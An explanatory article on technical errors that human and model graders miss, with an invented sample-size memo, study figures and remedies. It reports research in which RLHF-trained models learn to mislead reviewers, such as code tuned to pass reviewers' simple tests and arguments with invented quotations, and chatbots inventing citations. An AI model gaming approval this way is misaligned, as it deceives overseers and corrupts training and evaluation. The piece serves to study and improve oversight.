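# Plausible-looking technical errors that human and model graders miss

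## What this kind of error is and why it gets past a reader

AI systems write reports, research papers, plans and answers that combine ordinary prose with *embedded technical content*, which is more exact material such as formulas, proofs, code, citations, figures, tables and computed numbers. This content can look right on a quick reading and still be wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

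A *grader* is a person (a *human reviewer*) or an AI model (a *model grader*, also known as an LLM judge, after "large language model") that judges an output, usually before anyone relies on it. An *overseer* is a person or organisation that relies on graders to decide whether to accept, reward or use an AI system's work, such as a company training a model or a hospital deciding whether to act on a report.

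### An invented example: the trial memo

Suppose a hospital research team wants to test a new blood-pressure drug against a placebo and asks an AI system how many patients to enroll. The system replies with a one-page memo.

> We recommend 32 patients per group, 64 in total. Systolic blood pressure in this population has a standard deviation (σ) of 10 mmHg, according to a 2019 cohort study (full reference below). The smallest difference worth detecting (δ) is 5 mmHg. For a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, the number of patients per group is
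>
> n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(σ/δ) = 2 × 7.84 × 2 = 31.4,
>
> which we round up to 32. The script below does the calculation, and the power curve confirms that 32 patients per group give 80% power.

```python
from math import ceil
sigma, delta = 10, 5
z_alpha, z_beta = 1.645, 0.84
n = 2 * (z_alpha + z_beta)**2 * (sigma / delta)**2
print(ceil(n))
```

A smooth rising curve below the script plots power against patients per group, and a dashed line meets it at 32 patients and 80% power. The reference at the foot of the page has authors, a title, a journal, a volume and page numbers.

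The standard deviation measures how widely patients' readings spread. The significance level is the chance of announcing a difference when none exists, and a two-sided test allows for a difference in either direction. Power is the chance that the trial detects a difference of the stated size if that difference is real. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The terms are standard and the constants and arithmetic are correct, but four other things are wrong.

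| Part of the memo | What the reader sees | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | A standard-looking expression that gives 32 per group | The ratio σ/δ should be squared, which gives 63 |
| Code | A short script for the same calculation | It squares the ratio but uses 1.645, the constant for a one-sided test, and prints 50 |
| Citation | A complete reference for the standard deviation | The source does not exist |
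| Power curve | 80% power at 32 per group | The true power there is about 52% |

A team that followed the memo would recruit about half the patients it needs. If the drug worked exactly as well as hoped, the trial would have only slightly better than a 50% chance of detecting the effect. Even the figure of 63 depends on a standard deviation of 10, which nothing now supports.

### Miss rate and false alarm rate

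A grader's *miss rate* is the share of wrong items that it fails to flag. Its *false alarm rate* is the share of correct items that it flags as wrong. Neither rate means much alone, since a grader that flags every item as wrong has a miss rate of zero.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) gives a small question-answering example in which a grader that required an exact match with a reference answer rejected 48 of 115 correct answers (a 42% false alarm rate) and accepted none of 26 wrong ones (a 0% miss rate). A looser matching rule rejected only 19 of the correct answers (17%) but accepted 2 of the wrong ones (8%).

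Authors use conflicting terms for these quantities. The same paper calls the 48 correct answers that the grader rejected "misses", though they are false alarms in the sense above. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) calls the miss rate the "false positive rate". *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counts valid work as the positive class, so its "false negative rate" is the false alarm rate, and the miss rate is one minus its "true negative rate".

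An overseer often also wants to know how much of the accepted work is wrong, which depends on how much was wrong to begin with. Suppose a grader misses 30% of wrong proofs and falsely flags 5% of correct ones. The University of Washington's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* put the share of AI-generated proofs that are correct at perhaps three-quarters, though newer models have probably surpassed that. Out of 1,000 such proofs, the grader would pass about 712 correct ones and 75 wrong ones, so roughly one accepted proof in ten would be wrong. If the same grader checked 1,000 attempts at hard open problems, of which only 100 were correct, it would pass 95 correct attempts and 270 wrong ones, so nearly three-quarters of what it accepted would be wrong.

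Nie and colleagues turn this into a formula for the burden on experts. If p is the share of correct items, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then the number of accepted items an expert must read for each correct one is

1 + (1 − p)m / (p(1 − f)),

which comes to 3.8 in the second case. They also warn against plain accuracy as a measure here. A grader that rejected all 1,000 attempts would be right 90% of the time and useless.

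Both rates also depend on what counts as an error. Nie and colleagues classify each suspected error as not real, real but minor, or substantial, meaning that it invalidates the solution. Where the line falls depends on the purpose, because a slip that is harmless in a proof sketch could cause an accident in a working system. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an automated checker found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. The company's internal review had missed the mistakes and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived revision. A reader who cares only whether the theorems are true might say that the review missed little, while one who wants to build on the proofs would count eleven misses.

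### Reading, checking consistency and verifying

"I checked it" can describe three quite different activities.

*Reading for plausibility* means asking whether the content looks like competent work. It relies on *surface cues*, features that suggest quality without establishing it, such as notation, formatting, length or the number of references. It is fast and catches crude mistakes, but the trial memo passes this kind of reading.

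*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which three academics evaluated answers from four chatbots over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written which answer. They tended to judge credibility by the number of sources, regardless of quality, and they preferred longer answers. Some questions in the last round were about things that did not exist. One chatbot confirmed a fictitious summit on AI and democracy, listed its outcomes, and cited respectable references that dealt only with the surrounding topics. With three evaluators and mostly general questions, the study cannot show how often readers fall for such answers, but it does describe how this happens among readers who know they are taking part in an evaluation.

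*Checking consistency* means comparing one part of the output with another. In the memo, a reader who compares the formula with the script will see 1.96 in one and 1.645 in the other. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a round-up of recent cases, includes a real example. A psychology journal published a survey on generative AI and confidence at work, and the American Psychological Association promoted it in a press release. Sandra Grinschgl, a researcher at the University of Bern, looked closely at one of the bar charts and noticed that the bars' lengths did not match their labels. The journal retracted the paper after its author refused to share the data.

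The memo also shows the limit of checking for consistency. The formula, the recommendation of 32 and the power curve are consistent with each other, but all three are wrong. The script is inconsistent with them and also wrong. A reader who notices the inconsistency learns that there is an error but not what the correct answer is, and a reader who goes with the majority will keep the 32.

*Verifying* means comparing the content with something outside the text: a textbook derivation, a library catalogue, a fresh simulation, or a *reference solution*, which is a trusted correct answer. The effort this takes varies widely. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) lists some of the easy cases: anyone can run a program, a small checking program can confirm a formal proof, and a numerical result can be rerun if its author has preserved the code and the computing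 environment. Open-ended theory has no such quick check. Even the easy cases need care. The memo's script produces 50 without any error message, and only someone who knows from another source that the answer is 63 can tell that 50 is wrong.

A grader can start out meaning to verify an answer and end up reading for plausibility. Oliveira and colleagues observed that once an answer felt useful and on topic, their evaluators became less likely to check its facts, dates or causal claims.

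### Why the errors arise and survive

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. As Oliveira and colleagues point out, this objective rewards coherence and plausibility over truth. Technical writing is so regular that a model can reproduce its form without knowing the facts. Sample-size calculations use the same few symbols in the same order, and every reference has authors, a year, a title and a journal. Further training on problems with checkable answers pushes models towards correctness, and current models do prove difficult theorems, but much technical content can't be checked automatically and so can't be used for this training. Readers are also used to human authors, whose fluent notation is a fair sign of competence because it takes years to acquire. Fluency is a much weaker sign in a model, which can learn to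 write the notation before it learns to use it correctly.

These errors are also small on the page. The memo's formula lacks one superscript, which halves the size of the trial, and OpenAI's three manuscripts failed because of a sign error. A false sentence in ordinary prose may conflict with something the reader already knows, but σ/δ and (σ/δ)² look equally plausible to anyone who isn't working through the derivation. Specialists can be fooled too. According to *Theoretical Physics Slop*, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim took a while to realise that a *Physics Letters B* article drawing on original work by OpenAI's GPT-5 was nonsense. He wrote of papers that pass peer review "because they look technically correct". This is one critic's verdict on one paper, but the journal's referees presumably also read it before it was published.

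Working through the derivation takes a lot of effort. The mathematician Henry Cohn writes, in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), that AI solutions are often cryptic and needlessly complicated, and that going through one carefully can be "exceptionally unpleasant and time-consuming" even when it turns out to be correct. Part of the difficulty is not knowing where to look. Nie and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on two tasks drawn from research-level mathematics, judging a whole solution and judging whether one specific suspected error was fatal. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen bad case as worse than a randomly chosen good one, where guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on specific errors. Confirming an error that someone else has pointed out is easier than finding it, and the reader of a finished memo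 has to find errors without that help.

The person who saves time by generating a document is often not the one who has to check it. *AI Debt* describes how the burden of under-verified output falls on judges, teachers, reviewers, clients and colleagues, who have their own deadlines. Density makes the problem worse. In the study by Oliveira and colleagues, evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, so their scrutiny weakened where errors were easiest to miss.

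Training can add to this problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the second one scores highly. Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities: correctness, which typically takes experts without a time limit to establish and so costs too much to measure at scale; the approval of a person in a hurry; and the automatic imitation of that approval, which training maximises. Where approval and correctness differ, a model can gain by looking right. Wen and colleagues reported an experiment in which this happened. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* does not dispute that the incentive exists, but it argues that major bugs may explain much of the result, and its rerun of one corrected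 experiment found no support for the original claims.

### Where a miss does harm

Misses matter in training because the grader's verdict becomes the *training signal*, the information from which the model learns. If graders approve the trial memo, training reinforces all of it, including the missing square. Occasional random misses mostly add noise, but systematic misses are worse. If graders never look up references, a model that invents them is consistently rewarded. Grading everything several times does not fix this. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* points out that averaging over independent runs of a model grader reduces the part of its error that varies from run to run, but not the part that stays the same.

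Missed errors also inflate *evaluation scores*, which overseers use to compare systems and judge whether one is ready for a job. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) made seven copies of one AI-written project, each with a *planted error*, a known mistake inserted on purpose. Seven model graders marked every copy three times. The untouched project averaged 95%. Six of the seven faulty copies still averaged between 90% and 95%, including one with a wrong headline result and one whose test script tested nothing. This is partly because the marking scheme spread the marks over 26 criteria, so a grader could notice an error yet deduct only a few points. An overseer who saw only the totals could not have told a sound project from one that reported the wrong finding.

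The last place is *use*, where people act on the content or build on it. A hospital that used the memo would put 64 patients through a trial with a poor chance of answering its question. In published research, the clearest count so far is of citations. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to Retraction Watch, they found that about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that does not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. All of these papers had passed whatever checks their journals applied. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, which the researchers link to the spread of AI writing tools, although the timing alone is not evidence of who or what invented a given reference.

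## How often human reviewers miss technical errors

In the main experiments, human reviewers missed roughly 30% to 80% of the errors. The reviewers ranged from freelancers with three minutes per answer to medical researchers who spent two hours on a paper. Several of the AI systems involved are long out of date, and the best evidence on experts comes from medical journals in the years before language models could write a passable paper. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often today's systems make mistakes, but a better one to how people read, which has presumably changed more slowly.

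### Reviewers with a few minutes per answer

In 2024, Wen and colleagues compared people's judgments of two small models' work on two tasks before and after RLHF. Each model had about seven billion parameters.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts and had dropped recruits who did badly in a trial phase, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued.

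The researchers calculated the miss rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted approval from people who had judged similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of ordinary chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

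The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's summary are in percentage points. In relative terms, the miss rate rose by about 60% on both tasks. Training barely improved the accuracy of the models' answers. Afterward, reviewers on the reading task were worse than chance at identifying wrong answers.

In a pilot study for the programming task, reviewers wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing two simple tests. The trained model's wrong programs then tended to pass every test that reviewers wrote. They were also more tangled and contained fewer of the boundary errors that reviewers looked for first. One program passed four of a reviewer's tests and completely convinced the reviewer, although it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. Reviewers missed these errors despite spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs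 (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests for them.

The ICLR Blogposts critique has since cast doubt on the claim that training caused the increase. The paper's own table of training data also casts doubt on it, because it lists the model's input on the reading task as the question and the two answers, without the passage. If the model did train without the passage, it had little chance to learn to be correct, and training would have rewarded it for sounding correct instead.

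This dispute doesn't affect the figures from before RLHF. Screened reviewers with a financial incentive to be accurate missed 30% to 47% of the wrong outputs from small models that had not yet been trained to win approval.

A study of ChatGPT produced a figure in the same range. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, 2023) gave 12 programmers, 11 of them students, 20 minutes to judge answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. Each question came with one answer from a person and one from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. Participants could search the web, read documentation and run code, but could not look up the original question or put it to ChatGPT. They got through about five questions each and failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time.

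The true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower because there were so few judgments. Participants correctly identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, so most of them did not think a person had written the errors they approved.

How often reviewers miss an error also depends on the kind of error. Kabir and colleagues analysed 517 ChatGPT answers themselves and found errors in 52%. Only 2% of the coding errors were syntax errors, which are hard to overlook because they stop a program from running. Faulty logic accounted for 48% and misuse of a library or function for 39%. Readers can notice these errors only if they know what the program should do.

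### Journal referees and other experts

Medical journals have tested expert reviewers by sending them papers with planted errors. *Peer review* (Smith, 1997) describes an experiment with a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, was about to publish. Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ* and two colleagues inserted eight errors into the paper and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. Of the 221 who responded, 16% found no errors. The median reviewer found two, and nobody found more than five.

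A larger trial gave similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. The training trial enrolled 607 reviewers, and between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed between 67% and 71%. They missed these errors despite spending an average of just under two hours on each manuscript, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review.

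These figures count errors, but an editor has to decide about whole papers, and a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may see no reason to list eight more. In all three papers, reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a way of assigning patients to treatments that makes the groups differ from the start. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had found it, against fewer than 40% of the others. So a reviewer can miss most of the errors in a bad paper and still recommend rejecting it. But reviewers who did not recommend rejection also found fewer errors overall, which suggests that many of them let the paper through because they had missed its errors.

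For AI output, the count of individual errors is often the more relevant measure, because people who use an AI system to draft a report usually correct the draft instead of rejecting it. Someone who corrects three of nine errors leaves six in a document that now counts as reviewed.

The little evidence here on natural errors is no more encouraging than the evidence on planted ones, which could be harder to spot. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Many such deficiencies are omissions, which readers can notice only if they know what should be there.

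A more recent case is Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of about 2,500 very difficult academic questions written to test AI systems. Experts reviewed the questions before the benchmark's makers accepted them. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers. The benchmark's maintainers later ran their own expert review of questions in these fields and put the figure at about 18%. One disputed question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, which decay within about a millisecond, and theory predicts that it would be a solid at room temperature.

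Two features of the process help explain this. Reviewers did not have to fully verify an answer if that would take more than about five minutes, and a question could enter the benchmark only if leading AI models failed it. A question with a wrong official answer passes that filter easily, because a model that gives the right answer counts as having failed. The filter therefore raised the share of such questions before any expert saw them. The reviewers' miss rate also depends on how many wrong answers they rejected, so neither 29% nor 18% measures it.

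### Surface cues

All these reviewers had some way of checking the content, yet they often approved flawed content, probably in part because they relied on surface cues. Two experiments isolated such a cue by making it useless for judging the content.

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, recruited 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees, mostly master's, through an online labour market. They read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about the job prospects of former prisoners, and scored the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had picked one of the two abstracts at random and added a sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation was meaningless in either context.

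| Field of the reader's degree | Readers | Average change in score with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The sentence containing the equation raised the score when it should have lowered it, though the overall effect was small next to the variation between readers, which had a standard deviation of 21 points. Eriksson did not ask anyone whether the equation made sense, so the result isn't a miss rate. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

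Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with references in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. In March 2024, 303 members of the public each put ten questions to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. About half of those who saw citations got relevant links from a web search, while the rest got links taken at random from other participants' questions.

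Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. They checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. Checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, so they must have read a source for even fewer answers.

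When participants looked at a random citation, its trust advantage disappeared. Those answers averaged 7.55 for trust, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. This doesn't prove that looking lowered their trust, because people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to look. The participants also chose their own questions, and the researchers measured trust but not whether the answers were right.

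The evidence conflicts on whether extra citations make readers trust an answer more. The three academics studied by Oliveira and colleagues gave more credit to answers with more references, but the participants in the study by Ding and colleagues trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The second study was randomised and had a far larger sample, so its result deserves more weight, at least for lay readers and short answers. Oliveira and colleagues also cite research by Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that people place more confidence in longer answers and in confident wording, even when the longer answers are less accurate.

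When Kabir and colleagues asked the programmers in their study why they had missed an error, seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations had made them believe the answer.

### Limited time and merged criteria

Readers rely more on surface cues when they have no time for anything else. The passages in the reading task were about 5,000 tokens long, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, but reviewers had only three minutes. They could look for a few relevant lines but otherwise had to rely on the model's argument, which sometimes included invented quotations. The benchmark's official answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

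Reviewers in a hurry tend to do the easiest checks first. Programmers try a simple input or look for a familiar type of mistake, which leaves the errors that take more work to find. Kabir and colleagues observed that participants often missed errors when checking an answer meant running code or reading long documentation.

More time alone does not solve the problem, as the *BMJ* reviewers show. An error in a paper's method could be almost anywhere, and two hours is not enough to reconstruct a clinical trial. None of these researchers varied only the time allowed, so their results can't be used to estimate how much an extra ten minutes would help.

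A second shortcut is to replace several questions with one. Oliveira and colleagues asked their three evaluators to score chatbot answers separately on criteria such as correctness, depth, relevance and bias, but the evaluators confused the criteria. They treated correctness as depth or being up to date, and relevance as agreement or consistency. Some gave high scores alongside negative comments. When a chatbot failed to provide a proper travel timetable, one evaluator gave it the lowest score for relevance, another a middling score, and the third the highest score without comment.

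When a scoring form has a separate line for accuracy, a high mark on that line may mean only that the reviewer liked the answer.

Over three rounds, the evaluators also became more tolerant of speculation as long as the answer seemed useful. In the last round, the researchers replaced the scores with a yes-or-no form for reporting errors. One chatbot correctly stated that a UNESCO charter mentioned in the question did not exist, then listed the changes the charter had supposedly made. None of the three evaluators reported the contradiction.

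The study can't separate the causes of the drift because the researchers changed both the tasks and the forms between rounds, and everyone involved complained of overload. But the participants were academics who studied generative AI and knew the purpose of the exercise, so ignorance of how chatbots fail probably doesn't explain the drift.

### Missing expertise

People who know a field are less impressed by irrelevant material from it. In Eriksson's experiment, readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology gave no extra credit for the meaningless equation. He points to a similar result from 2008, when Deena Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. Non-experts found the padded explanations more satisfying, while neuroscientists found them no better or even worse. Eriksson notes that his experiment didn't test whether mathematical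 training caused the difference, and that people who choose technical degrees may differ in other ways.

Recognising that an equation is out of place is much easier than finding a wrong sign in an equation that belongs there. There is only weak evidence that expertise is enough for the harder task. Six of the 12 programmers blamed their misses on a lack of expertise, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and missing errors in it, though a sample of 12 could have revealed only a very strong one. The *BMJ* reviewers were experts by any ordinary standard and still missed about 70% of major errors, and OpenAI's internal reviewers missed nontrivial mistakes in 11 mathematics preprints.

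The students and the *BMJ* reviewers in the table below had different tasks, so their results don't show that experts do worse than students. The students had to accept or reject each program, and someone guessing at random would reject half of the wrong ones on average. The *BMJ* reviewers had to find and describe each error, which nobody can do by guessing.

| Study | Reviewers | Time | Result |
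|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | General public | About 17 minutes for ten questions | Trusted answers more with random citations than with none; checked 10% of answers with citations |
| Wen and colleagues, reading | Screened freelancers, not subject experts | 3 minutes per answer | Missed 41–47% of wrong answers before RLHF, 65–70% after |
| Eriksson | People with postgraduate degrees, mostly outside science | About 5 minutes | Scored research 4.7 points higher with a meaningless equation |
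| Wen and colleagues, programming | Students with programming experience | 10 minutes per program | Missed 30% of wrong programs before RLHF, 48% after |
| Kabir and colleagues | Programmers, mostly students | 20 minutes for about five questions | Missed 39% of wrong answers |
| Godlee's experiment, in Smith | Medical journal reviewers | No figure given | Median reviewer missed six of eight errors |
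| Schroter and colleagues | Medical journal reviewers | About 2 hours per paper | Missed 67–71% of major errors on average |

### Rare errors

Errors were common in nearly all of these experiments. Wen and colleagues balanced most of their sample between right and wrong outputs, ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions that the programmers saw, and all of the journals' test papers were faulty. Someone reviewing the work of a good current model may see dozens of correct items for each wrong one, which probably makes the wrong one harder to catch.

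People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Their volunteers looked for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent objects, much as a baggage screener looks for a weapon. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

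People who rarely find anything seem to give up each search sooner. They also seem to come to demand stronger evidence before they report a target, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more targets. A reviewer who has just approved forty correct calculations might do the same, skimming the next one and assuming that an odd-looking step is probably fine.

No experiment described here tested this on formulas, code or citations, so applying the image results to technical documents is an inference. If it holds, the miss rates above underestimate how often reviewers miss errors when errors are rare.

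Fewer errors can get through in total even when reviewers miss a larger share of them. With Wolfe's figures, a screener who looks at 1,000 images misses 35 tools when half of the images contain one, but only three when one in a hundred does. When an AI system improves, fewer errors will usually go undetected, although reviewers will be worse at finding the ones that remain. This is a good trade unless a single missed error can do great harm.

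### What reduces misses

Training reviewers does little, though researchers have tested it more thoroughly than any other remedy. In the *BMJ* trial, some reviewers attended a face-to-face course, others worked through a self-teaching package, and a control group did neither. According to an account on a site run by ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing in biology, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the control group soon afterwards, but the benefit had gone six months later.

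Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors, while untrained reviewers found 2.7. The miss rate was therefore about six percentage points lower with training, but this result comes from a single study, and Cochrane rated the evidence as low-certainty. The review also found that emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how completely papers were reported.

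Training made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. But every paper in the trial was faulty, so the trial can't show how many sound papers the stricter reviewers would also have rejected.

Adding reviewers should help more, though less than simple arithmetic suggests. If each reviewer found a random 29% of the errors, roughly the average for the first *BMJ* paper, three reviewers working separately would find about 64% between them. But the reviewers did not find errors at random. They repeatedly caught biased randomisation, while errors concerning the study's context were among those they were particularly likely to miss. *Shared errors*, the mistakes that graders tend to have in common, limit how much a third reviewer can add. Reviewers with different backgrounds, or assigned different parts of the document, should overlap less.

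The experiments also suggest making it easier for reviewers to check claims against something outside the text. Participants in the study by Kabir and colleagues asked for links to official documentation and a way to run code on the spot. In the citation experiment, glancing at a web address was associated with a loss of the unearned trust, but people did this for only one answer in ten. A review form could require this check. Asking for the line in the source that supports a claim, or for the result of a fresh calculation, also leaves less room for a general impression than asking for a score out of five. An AI critic can also help by giving the reviewer specific suspected errors to confirm or dismiss.

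Planting errors may help reviewers catch real ones when errors are rare. Wolfe and other colleagues later found that short bursts of searching with common targets and feedback on every answer improved people's performance when targets became rare again. The equivalent in document review would be to mix known errors into the work and promptly tell reviewers which ones they missed.

Developers can also limit how much training raises the miss rate by rewarding models for actual correctness instead of predicted approval. Wen and colleagues repeated their training with this change and had people judge the outputs on 160 of the questions. The models became more accurate, and the miss rate rose much less than it had under the original rewards. This approach requires already having a trusted way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

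## How often model graders miss technical errors

In tests on research papers, model graders missed between 40% and 94% of the errors that researchers had planted. A system that looked only for mistakes had the lowest miss rate, and systems that used older models to write general reviews had the highest. All of these models are more than a year old, so the best current graders probably miss fewer. Model graders have also probably found thousands of mistakes in papers that had passed human review.

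### How a model grader works

A model grader is a language model prompted with the original task, the output to judge and instructions for judging it. The grader generates a verdict, sometimes with an explanation, and a program extracts the verdict from the text.

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes three common set-ups for model graders. In single-answer scoring, the grader scores one answer. The designer can add a rubric that describes what each score requires, or name one aspect to judge, such as factual accuracy. In pairwise comparison, the grader picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In reference-based grading, the grader also receives a reference solution.

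Single-answer scoring and pairwise comparison don't require the grader to redo the work. If an overseer asks a grader to score the trial memo's accuracy from 1 to 10, the grader can catch the missing square by recalling or deriving the formula, calculating 63 and comparing it with the memo's 32. Models that reason at length before answering may well do this. But a grader can also produce a plausible score from how closely the memo resembles good work, and an overseer who sees only a "9" can't tell whether the grader checked the calculation. In pairwise comparison, if both memos make the same error and recommend 32 patients, the grader will still tend to prefer one of them, perhaps for its presentation.

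A reference solution makes grading much easier because the grader only has to notice that two answers, such as 32 and 63, differ. But graders have a reference solution only when someone already knows the answer.

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to tell the grader to solve the problem before judging. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that this raised accuracy by 0.7% for GPT-4-Turbo and 7% for GLM-4. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) found that removing such an instruction from a popular benchmark's grading prompt had very little effect on the verdicts. Both results concern models from 2024. Many newer models work through a problem by default, so the instruction may matter even less for them.

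### Early tests

Model graders did poorly in two studies from the first half of 2024. In one, Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo plant errors in its own answers, and people then checked the errors. Some were technical, such as a wrong unit, a calculation mistake, or 2πr in place of πr². There were 2,400 altered answers, including 516 with harmless changes as a control. On average, five popular graders missed the drop in quality more than half the time. They did better when given a reference solution. Sometimes a grader described the error correctly in its explanation but left the score unchanged.

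*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models as graders on errors that models had made naturally. Fourteen experts spent 90 hours annotating 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2. The paper reports *recall*, the share of errors that a grader finds, which is one minus the miss rate. Even the best models had very low recall, and all did much worse than people. Majority votes over repeated runs or several models did not help. The open models often gave a wrong reason for a correct verdict.

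### Small changes in short answers

For *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) collected top-rated, human-written answers from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum. They had a language model alter each answer by reversing a statement or swapping one term for another, such as RNA for DNA. Annotators kept 1,001 altered answers that read naturally and were false.

The researchers tested nine models, from very small ones up to GPT-4o. When the models judged one answer at a time, accuracy ranged from 49% to 71%, with GPT-4o at 67%. Guessing would score about 50%. When the models saw the altered answer beside the original, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 60% and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 67% to 50%, even though the difference between the two answers should have helped them find the error. The researchers concluded that comparing answers is harder than judging them separately, but Gemma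 3 12B improved from 65% to 71% when comparing.

The models also had to mark where the error was. GPT-4o marked the swapped term in 47% of cases, and the other eight did no better. When models marked the wrong place, the text they marked was unrelated to the error about 61% of the time, and was often a technical term or a stock scientific phrase. So a grader that correctly calls an answer wrong may have marked something that is right, and an overseer who collects only verdicts would not notice.

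GPT-4o dates from 2024 and most of the others are small, so these percentages are a poor guide to current graders.

### Errors planted in whole papers

A research paper has far more text in which an error can go unnoticed. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built a test from papers accepted at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each listed the main claims of 623 papers.
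2. For each claim, the model rewrote one or more passages to introduce a conceptual flaw that undermined it.
3. A fresh copy of the same model screened the errors. The researchers discarded any that it considered invalid or too easy, and any that it could find when told that the paper contained a broken claim.
4. The researchers compiled the altered papers as PDFs and kept at most one error per paper from each model, which left 713 cases.

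Five models then received the PDFs with instructions to find errors. Each could return up to ten passages, most serious first. The researchers counted a hit if any passage closely matched the wording of the planted error, or if a model judge decided it referred to the same error. This automatic rule matched the verdict of two human annotators in 246 of the 253 sampled cases where the annotators agreed with each other.

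| Model | Found with its first passage | Within the first three | Within ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek led partly because they made more guesses. They typically returned nine passages per paper, while Gemini returned four. Someone working through GPT-5's lists would read about 22 passages for each planted error found. Some of the other passages may contain genuine errors, which the test did not count.

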